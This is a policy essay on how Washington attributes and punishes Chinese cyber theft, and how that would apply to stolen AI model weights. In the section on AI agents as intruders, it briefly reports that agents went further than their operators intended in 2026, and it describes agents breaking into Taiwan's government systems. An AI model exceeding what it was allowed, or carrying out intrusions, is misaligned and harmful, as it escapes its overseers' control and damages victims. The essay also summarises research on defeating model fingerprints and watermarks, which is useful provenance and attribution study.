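Public proof is also difficult because some of the best evidence comes from American spying. Lin writes that monitoring tools already in place reportedly helped Washington blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Publishing such evidence shows the other side where to look for American surveillance. Goldsmith and Williams argue that even indictments must compromise that surveillance to some extent. So governments often ask the public to take their word. *State Responsibility and Attribution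 of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* (Banks, 2017) notes that American agencies gave no evidence in their October 2016 statement blaming Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. Beijing exploits this reluctance. After Washington blamed it for the theft of federal personnel records in 2015, Beijing called the speculation neither "responsible nor scientific", according to *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues.

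Each step in attributing a theft adds doubt. Suppose officials are 95 per cent sure that a theft took place, 90 per cent sure which machines were used if it did, 90 per cent sure who operated them if they have the right machines, and 60 per cent sure that the government ordered the theft if they have the right people. They can then be about 77 per cent confident in a case against the people, but only about 46 per cent confident in a case against the government. These figures are invented, and the calculation applies only if investigators must establish each step in turn. A source inside the Chinese government could reveal the order without anyone tracing a computer, much as Vetrov's documents exposed the KGB.

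### What investigators could prove by 2014

In January 2010 Mandiant wrote that there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved in the hacking it saw, but in February 2013 it linked such hacking to a specific Chinese army unit.

Mandiant had attributed nearly 150 break-ins over seven years to a single group, which it called APT1. The hackers reached their victims through servers elsewhere, and Mandiant observed some of those connections. Over two years it recorded 1,905 logins from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them in China. In 1,849 of the logins, the operator's computer had a Simplified Chinese keyboard setting. Another tool the group used to relay traffic led to 614 addresses, all of them Chinese, and 613 of these belonged to four blocks in Shanghai.

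Mandiant then compared the group with Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The unit had a twelve-storey building in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. Two of the group's four main networks served Pudong, and one of the hackers, who called himself SuperHard, had given the district as his location. The unit also wanted staff who knew English and network operations, and China Telecom had given it special fibre-optic lines for national defence. Mandiant said it had used no classified information.

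Mandiant's last link between the hackers and the unit was circumstantial, since an internet address in Shanghai does not identify a building. The company conceded one other "unlikely possibility", that a secret and well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. China's defence ministry replied that hackers hijack internet addresses every day. The American security analyst Jeffrey Carr complained that Mandiant had not seriously tested rival explanations. Still, anyone framing the unit would have had to keep up the deception for years while hacking companies in twenty industries.

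The indictment of May 2014 closed much of the gap by naming five officers of the unit. One of them, Wang Dong, was allegedly the hacker whose online name, UglyGorilla, Mandiant had published. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, three of the men broke into networks or tried to, while the other two supported them, for instance by managing the domain accounts they used. The indictment also connected the unit to a beneficiary, alleging that the unit had assigned one officer to do programming for a state-owned steel company, including work on a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries.

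Of the 31 counts, only one alleged economic espionage and one alleged trade secret theft. The others concerned hacking and identity theft, for which prosecutors would not have had to prove who owned a secret or which government would benefit. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin Speaks*, Carlin said the "independence and credibility of our criminal justice system" backed the charges. But no trial tested the evidence. A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and needs only probable cause to indict.

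### Whether doubt was an excuse

There is good evidence that by this time Washington was using doubt about the culprit as an excuse, or at least that other concerns mattered more. Two sources told The Christian Science Monitor that the White House had planned the charges for mid-to-late 2013 but put them off because of the uproar over Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. If so, prosecutors were ready, or nearly ready, months before they acted. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two members of APT10, but no sanctions accompanied the charges. Goldsmith and Williams cite a report that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had blocked sanctions to protect trade talks.

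Washington also acted on disputed evidence against North Korea, a weaker country. The attack on Sony became public on November 24, 2014, and the FBI blamed North Korea for it on December 19. Obama imposed new sanctions two weeks later, although several independent security experts had questioned the FBI's evidence. The case differs from Chinese technology theft because the attackers destroyed Sony's computers as well as stealing data. But Washington also had almost no trade with North Korea to lose.

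Defenders of the explanation reply that the government can be confident about who was responsible and still lack proof that others will accept. Allies that join sanctions against China risk their own exports, so they want to see the evidence, and they have had more reason to ask for it since Washington made false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Hackers also adapted. Goldsmith and Williams think Chinese hacking appeared to fall after 2015 partly because hackers got better at hiding their work or their links to the state.

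The reply is strongest when the thief is a contractor, a company or an insider. It does little to explain the treatment of Unit 61398. Washington charged serving officers with stealing information useful to state-owned companies, but the indictment did not name those companies and Washington did not sanction them.

### How much proof each response needs

Washington needs very different amounts of proof for different responses, and the amount does not rise steadily with the severity of the measure.

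| Response | Who decides | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Private protest | State Department | None |
| Indictment | Grand jury | Probable cause |
| Criminal conviction | Jury or judge | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Blocking sanctions | Treasury or State Department | Enough evidence to survive a lawsuit, some of it secret |
| Entity List | Committee of several departments | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts |
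| Tariffs | President and Trade Representative | A finding of unfair practices, not of a particular theft |
| Diplomatic expulsion | State Department | None |
| Covert disruption | President, or officials he authorises | No public standard |
| Armed force | President, with or without Congress | No agreed international standard |

The US government needs much less proof to cripple a company or close a consulate than to imprison one thief, which requires the strongest proof of any response. This helps explain why economic measures are attractive when the evidence is secret or incomplete.

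International law allows a state to take countermeasures only against the state responsible for a wrong. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that press the other state to stop. Davis, in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*, argues that the law does not excuse a government that targets the wrong state, so a careful government needs something like proof beyond reasonable doubt. International law has no clear rule on how much evidence an accuser must publish. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, argues that governments that publicly blame a state should provide enough evidence for outsiders to check the claim. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted such a rule and call public attribution a political decision.

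### The acquittal of Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese company, faced an export ban and a criminal trial over the same alleged theft. Prosecutors said its president had worked with two engineers who left the American chipmaker Micron for the Taiwanese company UMC. Micron's memory designs allegedly reached Fujian Jinhua through its manufacturing deal with UMC.

The Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List on October 30, 2018, two days before the Justice Department announced charges against the company. The official rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), cites a significant risk that the company would become involved in activities harmful to national security, but makes no finding of theft. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) comes closer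 to an accusation. It mentions "likely U.S.-origin technology" and warns that the company's output threatened American suppliers of military components. The department did not have to give notice or invite comments before it acted.

According to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, the company was within months of full production at its $6 billion plant when the listing stopped it from buying American chipmaking equipment. American and European suppliers and engineers also left.

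Prosecutors seemed to have a strong case against Fujian Jinhua. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, paid $60 million and helped the prosecution. A district court in Taiwan had convicted three UMC employees of leaking Micron's secrets to Fujian Jinhua, according to Saleem's *Micron (NASDAQ: MU) Finds Vindication*. But the three people charged in the United States never came to San Francisco for trial, and in February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Fujian Jinhua. She concluded that prosecutors had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data, the South China Morning Post reports. Her one-page written order gives no substantive reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024), so it doesn't show where the evidence fell short.

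The two decisions are consistent, because a company can pose a risk without being provably guilty. But the decision that needed less proof caused the greater harm, more than five years before the verdict. The acquittal did not automatically reverse that decision. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

### Proving that someone stole a model

The theft of a weights file could be easier to notice than the theft of a chip design because the file is so large, but copying it leaves the original in place and working. Linwei Ding's much smaller theft from Google shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. He pasted text from the company's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them over about a year. According to the indictment, Google found the uploads only after it learned, in late December 2023,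 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. An insider who carried weights out on a hard drive and didn't promote a start-up would leave his employer less evidence to find.

The thief could also run the model in secret. In the Sinovel case, prosecutors could point to turbines in Massachusetts that ran the stolen software. If an intelligence service kept a stolen model for its own hackers, investigators would have no commercial product to inspect.

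Even if investigators traced the copy to a Chinese AI company, they would have to connect the theft to Beijing. The company would have strong commercial reasons to steal without orders. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, so Beijing could demand a stolen model, but the law does not show that Beijing ordered the theft. Washington could avoid part of this problem by asking Beijing to shut down the copy. If Beijing refused, Washington could object to the government's own conduct, even though the refusal would not prove that Beijing had ordered the theft.

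### What fingerprints and watermarks can prove

American investigators could find strong evidence of copying by comparing the suspect's weights with the original, but they would first have to obtain the suspect's weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues calculate how likely a resemblance between two sets of weights would be if the models had been trained separately. Their tests indicated that the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was derived from Meta's Llama 2, as Mistral had already acknowledged.

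Cruder comparisons are less convincing. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistical patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied copying, and critics said the same measure also gave high scores to pairs of models that nobody suspected of copying. The dispute did not end in agreement, even though anyone could download both models.

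More often, investigators could only ask the suspected copy questions. A developer can prepare by planting fingerprints, secret questions that the model has learned to answer in an unusual way. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 of them in a small Llama model without noticeably harming it. Having many is useful because once a developer reveals a question to prove theft, the thief can block it. But the method is fragile against a determined thief. Later in 2025, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and other colleagues defeated ten fingerprinting methods while keeping the models useful.

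Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way to trace a model's origin without the developer marking it in advance. Models retain the examples they saw late in training slightly better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled its training data at random, an unrelated model should not reflect that order, so a match suggests that a model was derived from the developer's. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), they tested more than 40 modified versions of open models. In all but six cases, the chance that an unrelated model would match so strongly was about one in a hundred million or less. The test requires knowing the training order, and the models tested had at most 12 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

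Watermarks are less useful against a thief who has the weights. The usual kind is a statistical pattern in word choice that the developer's software adds as the model writes. A thief who runs the weights with his own software leaves it out. Watermarks can help against distillation, because a model trained on watermarked answers may pick up the pattern. But *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) showed that a copier can remove the inherited pattern and keep most of what the model learned.

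At best, these methods prove that one model descends from another. They do not show who took the file, and the company running the copy could claim to have received it from someone else in good faith.

### AI agents as intruders

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make the thief harder to trace. Mandiant traced hackers through human habits, such as a keyboard setting and tools they reused for years. An agent can write new tools for each target and does not need a person to log in. It may also go further than its operator intended, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026, so a break-in by an agent does not prove that anyone ordered it.

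The attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 was an early example. Lee reports that up to eight agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed the attack, identified the two open-source frameworks behind the tool but could not determine which model had run it. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an AI agent had broken into government systems but did not name a culprit.

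Hackers' AI agents can also help investigators when the agents run on someone else's servers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations, which it knew because it could see their requests. Lee points out that Chinese developers do not publish such reports. If the hackers ran a stolen model on their own machines, nobody else would see the requests, so one successful theft of weights could make the next theft harder to trace.

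### How a decisive loss would change the standard

The inequality so far leaves out the cost of punishing the wrong party. Call that cost W. Washington pays it only if the attribution is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − p, so a response is worth making when

p × d × H > C + q × E + (1 − p) × W

Solving for p gives the lowest confidence that would justify the response:

p > (C + q × E + W) / (d × H + W)

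A larger H lowers this threshold, while a costlier mistake or a greater risk of war raises it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sanctions on a company prevent 5 per cent of the harm, carry no risk of war and cost 2 units, plus 1 more if the company is innocent. The strike from the earlier example prevents 30 per cent of the harm and has an expected cost of 520 units, plus another 1,000 if the target is innocent.

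| Response | Ordinary theft, H = 100 | Decisive loss, H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on a company | 50 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Strike inside China | Not worth making even if certain | 95 per cent |

A decisive loss would therefore lower the standard of proof for the measures Washington already uses. It would also make officials consider measures they would otherwise have dismissed, which would require near-certainty. In practice, the law would set the minimum confidence needed for sanctions, since 3 per cent confidence would not meet the test of "reasonable cause to believe". Covert sabotage would require a standard somewhere in between. It needs no public proof, but officials would have to know where the copy was as well as who had taken it.

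Rid and Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution depends partly on the political stakes. High stakes can bring more investigators and better intelligence, but they can also make officials settle on a suspect too soon. The Energy Department did this with Wen Ho Lee after the apparent loss of the W88 design.

Courts would also be too slow. The case against Fujian Jinhua took more than five years to reach a verdict. Any response meant to take away the thief's head start would therefore have to rely on intelligence untested in court.

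## America's own espionage and the law on spying

A government that spies widely has a reason to keep the penalty for spying low. If Washington openly wrecked the computers of Chinese hackers and called it a fair reply to theft, other governments could cite that as a precedent the next time they found the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, in their own networks. The spying that the United States would have to give up as a result is part of C in the inequality, and this loss is bigger for Washington than for a country that spies little.

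The harm from setting a precedent also depends on the response. An indictment gives Beijing a precedent for charging NSA staff, but they can avoid arrest by not travelling to China. Open sabotage would set a much more damaging precedent. Secret sabotage sets hardly any precedent unless it comes to light, which may be one reason Reagan could approve the Farewell deception while US agencies routinely spied on the Soviet Union.

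### Snowden and Shotgiant

Newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, in early June 2013, two days before Obama met Xi in California and raised commercial hacking with him. Snowden had fled to Hong Kong, where he told a local paper that the NSA had hacked targets in the city and in mainland China. The uproar reportedly led the White House to postpone its charges against the officers of Unit 61398. That delay is probably the best evidence that America's own spying affected a decision about commercial theft.

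A more awkward disclosure came on March 22, 2014, when the *New York Times* and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei, whose equipment American officials had long described as a possible tool of Chinese spies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant* gives the operation's code name, Shotgiant. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perloth, 2014) reports that the NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese army. The agency also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's products so that it could spy through them in countries that bought them and, if the president ordered it, launch attacks.

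The NSA took the kind of material that Washington accuses China of taking. *The NYT on NSA's Huawei Penetration* (Goldsmith, 2014) quotes *Der Spiegel*'s report that the agency copied the secret source code of some Huawei products and read much of the staff's email, including that of the chief executive, Ren Zhengfei. The leaked documents did not reveal whether the NSA found any link between Huawei and the Chinese army. *The Diplomat* (2014) reports that William Plummer, a Huawei executive in the United States, said the Americans were doing to his company what they had always accused the Chinese of doing through it.

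The Justice Department announced the charges against the five Chinese officers less than two months after the Huawei story. So embarrassment about American spying delayed this mild response but did not prevent it.

### The personnel files

The mechanism had a clearer effect in 2015. Hackers had copied the records of background checks on more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. Applicants for security clearances tell that office about their debts, relatives and foreign contacts. The hackers also took more than five million people's fingerprints. Diffuse harm and weak attribution are weak explanations for the restraint that followed, because the victim was the government itself and the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, publicly called China the "leading suspect", as Garamone (2015) reports in *OPM computer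 attack highlights bigger issue*.

Clapper also expressed admiration for the operation at a symposium that June, saying "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and that American spies would not hesitate given the same chance (Welna, 2015). Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the NSA, called it honourable espionage. The administration took a similar view of Russian break-ins at government departments in 2014 and 2015. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, later described them as "information collection", which the United States does too. The Dispatch, which quotes him, reports that the administration did not retaliate.

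Clapper told senators that the loss of the personnel files could expose intelligence officers working under cover and would keep causing damage for years.

Goldsmith (2015), in *Why The Weak And Hesitant Response to the OPM Breach?*, gave America's own spying as only one of two reasons for the restraint. He argued that the United States was almost certainly trying to collect the same kind of information about Chinese officials, and could "hardly go ballistic" over something it did itself. He thought this also explained why governments usually punish a captured spy but not the country that sent him. His other reason was that harsh sanctions would do the United States more harm than good, because China could retaliate economically or diplomatically.

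At a Senate hearing on September 29, 2015, Clapper applied the first reason even to secrets that China had stolen from private companies and used to build weapons. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, had just confirmed that China had taken information from defence contractors and that it had helped China develop weapons. Senator Joe Manchin asked why Washington had not retaliated for Chinese fighter aircraft that closely resembled the American F-22 and F-35. Clapper replied that the United States practised cyber espionage too, and that people in glass houses shouldn't throw rocks, according to the U.S. Senate record. "That is astounding," said the committee's chairman, John McCain. Clapper protested that he had not called the thefts a good thing. A theft of frontier weights would look much like the thefts they were discussing.

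Later administrations were less tolerant of ordinary spying. In April 2021 President Biden expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned Russian technology companies, partly over SolarWinds, an operation in which Russian intelligence entered American agencies through a software company's updates. The Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company over Salt Typhoon in January 2025. Both were mainly spying operations of a kind the NSA might carry out itself. America's own spying therefore does not prevent it from imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats. There is no public case of Washington going further to punish a foreign state for spying, though restraints other than its own spying could also explain that.

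Trump has spoken more frankly about American spying than any other president. When Maria Bartiromo asked him in a June 2025 Fox News interview about Chinese hacking of American telephone networks and theft of intellectual property, he replied, "You don't think we do that to them? We do," according to The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*. His answer ignored the distinction American officials had spent years defending, between spying for national security and stealing trade secrets to help companies. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that Xi had raised American attacks in China and that "we spy like hell on them too", as Nextgov reports in *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). Five months later, his State Department sanctioned five Chinese targets over Linwei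 Ding's thefts from Google.

### The defence of the distinction

Washington answers the charge of hypocrisy by saying that it spies for different reasons. Clapper said that American agencies do not steal foreign companies' trade secrets for American companies, or give American companies intelligence to make them more competitive. James Lewis of CSIS argued in 2013 that unwritten rules govern espionage, and that China breaks them when it steals from foreign companies to help its own.

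The American rule against corporate theft restricts very little. Goldsmith (2014) reports in *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle* that American officials said the NSA could not spy on Airbus and give the results to Boeing, but could spy on foreign trade negotiators to help American negotiators. He adds that the NSA could also spy on Airbus to study the French economy. *Why the USG Complaints Against Chinese Economic Cyber-Snooping Are So Weak* (Goldsmith, 2013) quotes James Woolsey, a former CIA director, as saying in 2000 that the United States steals secrets from foreign companies mainly to learn whether sanctions are working, who is paying bribes, and what dangerous dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) are in private hands.

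Goldsmith at first called the American complaints hypocritical, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) agreed in *NSA Hacks Huawei*. But two months after the Huawei disclosures, Goldsmith doubted that the word fit. He reasoned that a government that follows its own rule is not a hypocrite, and that it was better to ask whether anyone else has a reason to accept the rule. He found no basis for it in law. The rule suits a country that owns a great deal of intellectual property and spies a great deal, and China was in roughly the opposite position. He saw nothing wrong with promoting a rule that favoured the United States, and would have been pleased if it had worked, but he had never heard an explanation for it that was likely to persuade foreigners.

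Chinese officials make much the same objection, and accuse Washington of designing the rules to protect American companies while leaving the NSA free to spy on Chinese ones. They also find it hard to separate economic from security motives. The American analyst Peter Singer, quoted in Lawfare, said that to the Chinese, "gaining economic advantage is part of national security". Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, suggests that Beijing may see the theft of dual-use technology as security espionage, and so as compatible with Xi's 2015 pledge. Burke adds that the first Trump administration strengthened this argument by treating economic security as part of national security.

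American prosecutors have blurred the distinction as well. In 2017 the Justice Department charged two Russian intelligence officers and two criminal hackers over a break-in at Yahoo. The charges included economic espionage, although the officers wanted Yahoo's tools to read people's accounts. The blog emptywheel calls that charge bizarre, because the NSA does the same kind of thing and did it to Huawei.

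Still, other governments have endorsed the distinction. In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, agreed that no country should hack to steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit. That was a political promise, not a treaty, but Washington can cite it when the thief is helping a company, though not when the thief is helping an army.

### What the law forbids

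No treaty bans peacetime spying as such. In the Pentagon's view, neither does customary international law, the unwritten rules that form when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Paul Ney, then the department's top lawyer, argued in 2020 that states spy too often for such a ban to exist. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes him and cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of how existing law applies to hacking. The manual's experts concluded that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, but that a particular method may be. For example, a spy who crashed a hospital's computers while copying its files could break the law by causing that damage.

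International law does not clearly treat commercial espionage differently from other spying. Most lawyers think no separate ban exists, according to CCDCOE. *Economic Cyber Espionage and International Law* (Fidler, 2013) explains that world trade rules are of little help because they require a country to protect trade secrets within its own territory, but do not generally cover a government that steals them from another country. Fidler also wrote that no government regarded cyber espionage of any kind as a prohibited use of force.

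Lawyers disagree more about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes the main positions. France and the African Union hold that a state breaks the law whenever it enters foreign computers without permission. According to the Tallinn Manual and most Western governments, the intrusion must also have some effect, such as physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. The United States says only that an intrusion may be unlawful "in certain circumstances", which leaves the NSA and the military's Cyber Command free to operate abroad.

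This dispute matters because a state may lawfully take countermeasures only in response to a breach of international law. If China's intrusion broke no rule, the United States has no legal basis for them. If there was a breach, the injured state must first call on the other state to stop and normally announce that it intends to respond. Its countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and they must end once the other state complies.

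Timing may be a further obstacle to countermeasures. *Transnational State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage* argues that they are usually unavailable because the spying may be over before the victim can attribute it. That seems too strict. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a worked example of a state that steals from foreign technology companies, notes that a victim can still take countermeasures after the wrong has ended, unless the two sides have taken the dispute to a court or tribunal that can bind them. A victim may also use countermeasures to obtain reparation, so after a theft of weights it could demand that the thief delete the copies.

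The table applies these rules to each level of response.

| Response | What international law requires | Where lawyers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Private protest | Nothing | Very little |
| Indictment | Respect for diplomatic immunity | How far immunity protects other officials who acted on orders |
| Blocking sanctions | No prior wrong, in Washington's view | Whether a state may impose them without UN approval, which China disputes |
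| Tariffs and export controls | Compliance with trade agreements, or a security exception | Whether trade judges may review a claim of national security |
| Diplomatic expulsion | Nothing, since the host need not give a reason | Very little |
| Covert disruption | No breach of other rules, or a prior wrong that justifies a countermeasure | Whether entering a foreign network is unlawful by itself |
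| Armed force | An armed attack, actual or imminent, or Security Council approval | How much damage makes a cyber operation an armed attack |

Apart from some tariffs, Washington's public responses to Chinese technology theft have stayed fairly well within these limits. The law therefore explains little about why Washington so often brought indictments when it could have imposed sanctions.

International law does not clearly rule out covert disruption either. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, two American lawyers, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to train AI. They conclude that Chinese AI development is very unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. But they find no rule against cyber sabotage as such. They do not recommend an operation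 of this kind, but they think a carefully limited one could be lawful if it neither amounted to force nor coerced China in matters that are its own to decide.

Washington's vagueness about sovereignty makes a Chinese break-in harder to call unlawful, but it also makes an American break-in to delete the stolen file easier to defend. France could denounce the theft with more confidence but would need to justify its own intrusion as a countermeasure.

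### When the stolen secret is a model

A theft of weights would count as commercial or security espionage depending on what the thief wanted them for. If China's Ministry of State Security took an American model and used it to find weaknesses in American networks, the theft would be security espionage by Washington's own definition. If the ministry gave the weights to a Chinese company to sell, it would be commercial espionage. Beijing could easily do both, and American intelligence might detect only one of the two uses.

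To justify a severe response to the theft of a model's weights, American officials would have to argue that the model matters to the balance of power. But the stronger their argument, the more the model would resemble the targets they say all states may spy on. It would also fit Woolsey's description of a dangerous dual-use technology in private hands. Officials could avoid this problem by treating the weights as one company's trade secret, but that would support another indictment rather than a severe response.

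Kurosaki thinks the American position is becoming hard to maintain. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of advanced models, saying national security required it. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May but has continued to describe AI systems as vital assets. Yet a thief who copies weights leaves the original system working normally, so under the effects test he may have violated nothing. Kurosaki argues only that Washington cannot put off the choice much longer, not that it must adopt the French view.

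He also thinks a theft of weights would be worse than the theft of the personnel files, because the files were information about a capability and the weights are the capability itself. This is persuasive about the thief's gain. But Kurosaki is wrong to say that the victim loses the capability. The developer would still have its copy, though the United States would no longer be the only one to have the capability.

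A weaker legal complaint would not necessarily mean a weaker response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open sabotage of the stolen copy would prevent 20 per cent of the harm and that Washington is 90 per cent sure of the culprit. The operation would use resources worth 5 units, and the precedent would lose the United States spying worth another 40. Leaving aside escalation, if the theft does 100 units of harm, the expected gain from sabotage is 18, enough to justify the operation alone but not the operation and the precedent together. If the theft does 2,000 units of harm, the expected gain is 360, far more than the combined loss of 45.

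Washington could try to reduce the precedent's risk to American espionage by limiting it to the theft of frontier weights. The United States has the best models, so it has less reason to steal other countries'. But the NSA would surely like to examine the models that Chinese hackers and weapons designers use, and if it stole them, Beijing could apply the same rule to the United States.

### Private ownership and grave effects

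Private ownership of frontier weights matters in American law, since it lets prosecutors charge their theft as theft of a trade secret and lets the President use the 2023 Act. But private ownership has not kept companies off Washington's own list of targets. Huawei says its employees own the company, and the NSA took its source code anyway. The stolen fighter designs came from contractors, and Clapper still cautioned against condemning spying that the United States also does. International law protects private computers on a state's territory along with public ones, so ownership does not change the dispute over what counts as a violation.

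The other way is to say that some thefts are too harmful to count as ordinary spying. American officials moved in this direction in February 2020, when the Justice Department charged four Chinese army officers with stealing data on about 145 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. Attorney General William Barr said prosecutors normally left foreign military and intelligence work alone, but that the indiscriminate theft of civilians' data was an exception. The Cipher Brief reports that the lawyers behind the Tallinn Manual could not agree on whether remote spying becomes unlawful once it is severe enough. Austria has argued since 2024 that industrial cyber espionage can violate sovereignty, and Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving that way.

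The grave effects of stealing a model would come from what the thief later did with it. The Soviet theft of the atomic bomb design had consequences as serious as those of any theft on record, but Washington did not treat the copying itself as an armed attack. If China used a stolen model to shut down American power stations, Washington could respond to the shutdown under the ordinary rules on force, regardless of who had built the model. No single act would do comparable damage if China used the model only to speed up its own research.

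A decisive loss might strengthen one legal argument, the plea of necessity, which does not require a prior wrong by the other state. Under this plea, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so does not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. An American lawyer could use the plea to defend an operation that deleted a stolen model before China used it. Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested. It would fail if sanctions or better defences could prevent the harm, and it could not excuse an armed attack on China. Washington would also have to admit that the operation was otherwise unlawful, which American lawyers have worked hard to avoid saying about operations in foreign networks.

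## Economic dependence between the United States and China

China sells American manufacturers minerals that they cannot easily buy elsewhere, and it buys American chips, crops and aircraft. If Washington sanctions Chinese companies for theft, Beijing can cut off some of that trade, and the resulting losses are part of C in the inequality. Several reports describe officials holding back particular sanctions to protect trade talks, which is unusually direct evidence that the risk of such losses shaped decisions. But the 2018 tariffs show that a president can accept the losses.

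### Who pays for a sanction and who decides on it

Beijing can retaliate against specific American companies. In September 2025 its commerce ministry effectively banned three of them from trade with China and barred Chinese companies from selling three others goods with both civilian and military uses, according to WTOP News' *China sanctions 6 U.S. companies as trade frictions continue* (2025). The ministry accused the first three of military cooperation with Taiwan, but it could impose the same penalties in response to sanctions over theft. Beijing can also withhold a material that a whole industry needs.

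Companies that would lose from Chinese retaliation usually know it in advance. A carmaker that needs Chinese magnets or a chip designer with Chinese customers has good reason to lobby against a sanction. The companies that would benefit are those the sanction would protect from future thefts, but they don't yet know they would be targets, so officials hear more from companies that oppose sanctions.

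The division of powers within the government also makes restraint more likely. Federal prosecutors can indict hackers without the Treasury's consent, but the Treasury imposes most blocking sanctions and the Commerce Department publishes the Entity List. Both departments must also consider trade and business. This helps explain why Washington indicted Chinese hackers for years before it froze any of their assets. In the 2018 APT10 case, prosecutors brought an indictment while the Treasury reportedly held back sanctions to protect trade talks.

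### The sanctions threat of 2015

On April 1, 2015, President Obama signed Executive Order 13694, which let the Treasury freeze the property of foreign hackers. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) explains that the order covered significant thefts of trade secrets for commercial advantage and barred anyone sanctioned from entering the United States. The Treasury secretary decided whom to sanction but had to consult the secretary of state and the attorney general. Unlike the 2014 indictment of the five army officers, the order also applied to companies that knowingly used the stolen secrets.

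By late August American officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals, a few weeks before Xi was due in Washington for a state visit. In early September Xi sent his party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, there for several days of talks. On September 16 Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". The Chinese police had reportedly arrested a handful of hackers at the request of the United States. American officials held back the sanctions in the hope of an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, China’s Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying*.

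The two presidents announced the agreement on September 25. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, to answer the other's requests for help with investigations, and to hold regular high-level talks on cybercrime. Obama said he could still impose sanctions if the thefts continued. Three weeks later, Rollins and colleagues found that the Treasury had not yet used the order against anyone from any country.

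It is hard to say how much economic dependence influenced this. Obama gave up a sanction in return for a promise, and he might have done the same with a country that traded little with the United States. He also wanted Xi's cooperation on climate change, and the two leaders announced progress on it during the same visit. Dependence also worked in Washington's favour, because Chinese companies with American customers had a lot to lose if they were placed under blocking sanctions.

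The number of known break-ins fell. *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (Segal, 2016) cites counts by the security firm FireEye, which found 60 network compromises by the Chinese groups it tracked in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the first count predates the agreement by two and a half years, and FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, before Obama signed the sanctions order, so the threat of sanctions cannot have started it.

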